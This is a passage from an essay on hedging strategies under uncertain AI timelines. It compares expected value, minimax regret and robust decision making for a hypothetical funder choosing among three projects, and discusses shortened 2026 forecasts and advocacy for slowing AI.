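A hedge can lower the expected payoff. Suppose the funder splits her grant equally between the campaign and the training programme and gets half of each payoff. Her expected payoff falls from 13.8 to 11.4, but her chance of achieving something rises from 46% to 90%. If smaller grants are more efficient, because the first few trainees are the most promising, the split reduces the expected payoff by less and may even raise it.

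Ord thinks governments hedge too little against early arrival. He worries that people who work on AI risk hedge too much, but only tentatively, because it is hard to see everything they are working on. One reader disagreed about the second group, saying they do too much safety research, which they are unlikely to finish if timelines are short, and too little to delay AI. People can worry constantly about early arrival and still choose projects that would finish too late.

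A community can divide its effort between dates more easily than one person can. Ord recommends that somebody work on each plausible timeframe, but he doesn't think every individual has to hedge. People well placed to achieve something now should continue, and those with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years shouldn't give it up just because AI might come first.

The best choice for one more person depends on what the others are doing. Suppose a community of 1,000 equally able people accepts the first row of the table, so 360 of them should work on early arrival. If 600 already do, the next person adds about 1.6 times as much by working on late arrival. But someone who is twice as good at early work should still choose early work, so two people with identical forecasts can be right to make opposite choices.

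Funding many projects spreads the risk only if they finish at different times, or at least produce something useful along the way. Ten training programmes that all take five years, for example, would all finish too late if AI arrived in 2029.

### Expected value, regret and robustness

Ord lists trying to minimise feelings of regret among the common mistakes about timelines. People dread spending years on a project that AI suddenly makes obsolete, but he argues that feeling like a "chump" afterwards doesn't show that the decision was wrong. The funder who chooses the training programme has a 54% chance of feeling that way, even though her choice has the highest expected payoff.

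Decision theorists use "regret" for something else. It is the difference between what a choice pays and what the best choice would have paid in the same future. The minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest:

| AI arrives | Regret for campaign | Regret for training programme | Regret for new field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2028–2031 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
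| 2032–2036 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| After 2036, or never | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 30 | 10 | 30 |

The rule picks the training programme. It counts missed opportunities as well as wasted years, so it avoids the one-sided dread that Ord criticises. But it ignores probabilities, so it would still pick the training programme if AI had a 99% chance of arriving before the programme finished.

Robust decision making is a method for finding plans that do tolerably well across many futures. Planners test each plan against a wide range of conditions, find where it fails and revise it. This suits people who think nobody has enough evidence to justify a single distribution. If the funder considers a payoff of 10 good enough, the campaign is the most robust choice, since it yields 10 unless AI arrives in 2027. If she requires at least 20, the training programme succeeds in more futures. The method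 therefore replaces a judgement about probabilities with one about what is good enough, which may be easier to defend but is no more objective.

Expected value seems the best starting point because it is the only one of the three methods that accounts for how likely each date is. The other two are useful as checks. If a plan has a large possible regret, or achieves nothing in one of the futures, that is a reason to look for a cheap addition to it, even if the unchanged plan has the highest expected value.

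### The shorter forecasts of November 2026

Ord gave his advice before Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast for automated AI research to 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's view that, without a slowdown, there was a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

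Suppose the funder now gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 90% by the end of 2031 and 95% by the end of 2036. The expected payoffs fall to 5 for the campaign, 3 for the training programme and 2 for the new field. The campaign is now the best choice, and the training programme's expected payoff is down by almost four-fifths.

In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thinks that without a slowdown the median date for superintelligence may be early 2028, and that most nontechnical people in AI safety are doing work unlikely to produce results within 6 to 12 months. He wants them to press AI companies or the state of California to pause AI development or slow it greatly, or to lobby the federal government if a major AI incident happens. He recommends that technical people outside the companies measure AI progress and gather evidence of risk, but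 he wants some people to keep working on making AI safe in case superintelligence comes soon.

*It's still up to us in 2027* (Rodriguez, 2026) asks listeners of the 80,000 Hours careers podcast to move into AI safety. Rodriguez used to answer "maybe" when people asked whether they should, partly because many were already doing important work. She now says 2027 could be the last year in which most people can make a difference, though she accepts that there may be more time. A year in AI safety is a hedge with limited downside for someone who can return to their old work, but closer to a bet for someone who would have to abandon a ten-year project.

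These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, but a planner has to allow for the possibility. If there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that keeps AI from arriving before 2032, the campaign's expected payoff rises to 6.5 and the training programme's to 11.1, which makes the training programme the better of those two again. With these payoffs, any chance of such a slowdown above about 9% puts the training programme ahead. Someone who treats a no-slowdown forecast as a forecast of the actual date will therefore give up long projects too easily.

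This calculation leaves out the possibility that the campaign helps cause the slowdown. If it does, its benefits include the extra time it gives everyone else, and that time is more useful if people have already started projects that can use it. Work on a pause and work on long projects can then make each other more valuable.

Mowshowitz demands that a plan work if AI arrives in 2027 and have a fallback if it doesn't. None of the three projects meets this demand alone, because even the campaign finishes only at the end of 2027. A government could meet it by preparing emergency measures now while building institutions for the 2030s. The demand seems too strict for each individual. An author who spends five years on a book has no plan for 2027, but that is acceptable if enough other people have one.

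Anyone who issues a public warning also needs a plan in case the predicted date passes quietly. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz tells readers to prepare for upheaval in 2027 but also for reaching 2029 with the world looking mostly normal. Nate Silver gave Trump a real chance in 2016, and Mowshowitz thinks a quiet 2027 should hurt forecasters' credibility only about as much as a Hillary Clinton win would have hurt Silver's. Campaigners can use this defence only if they gave a probability with their warning.
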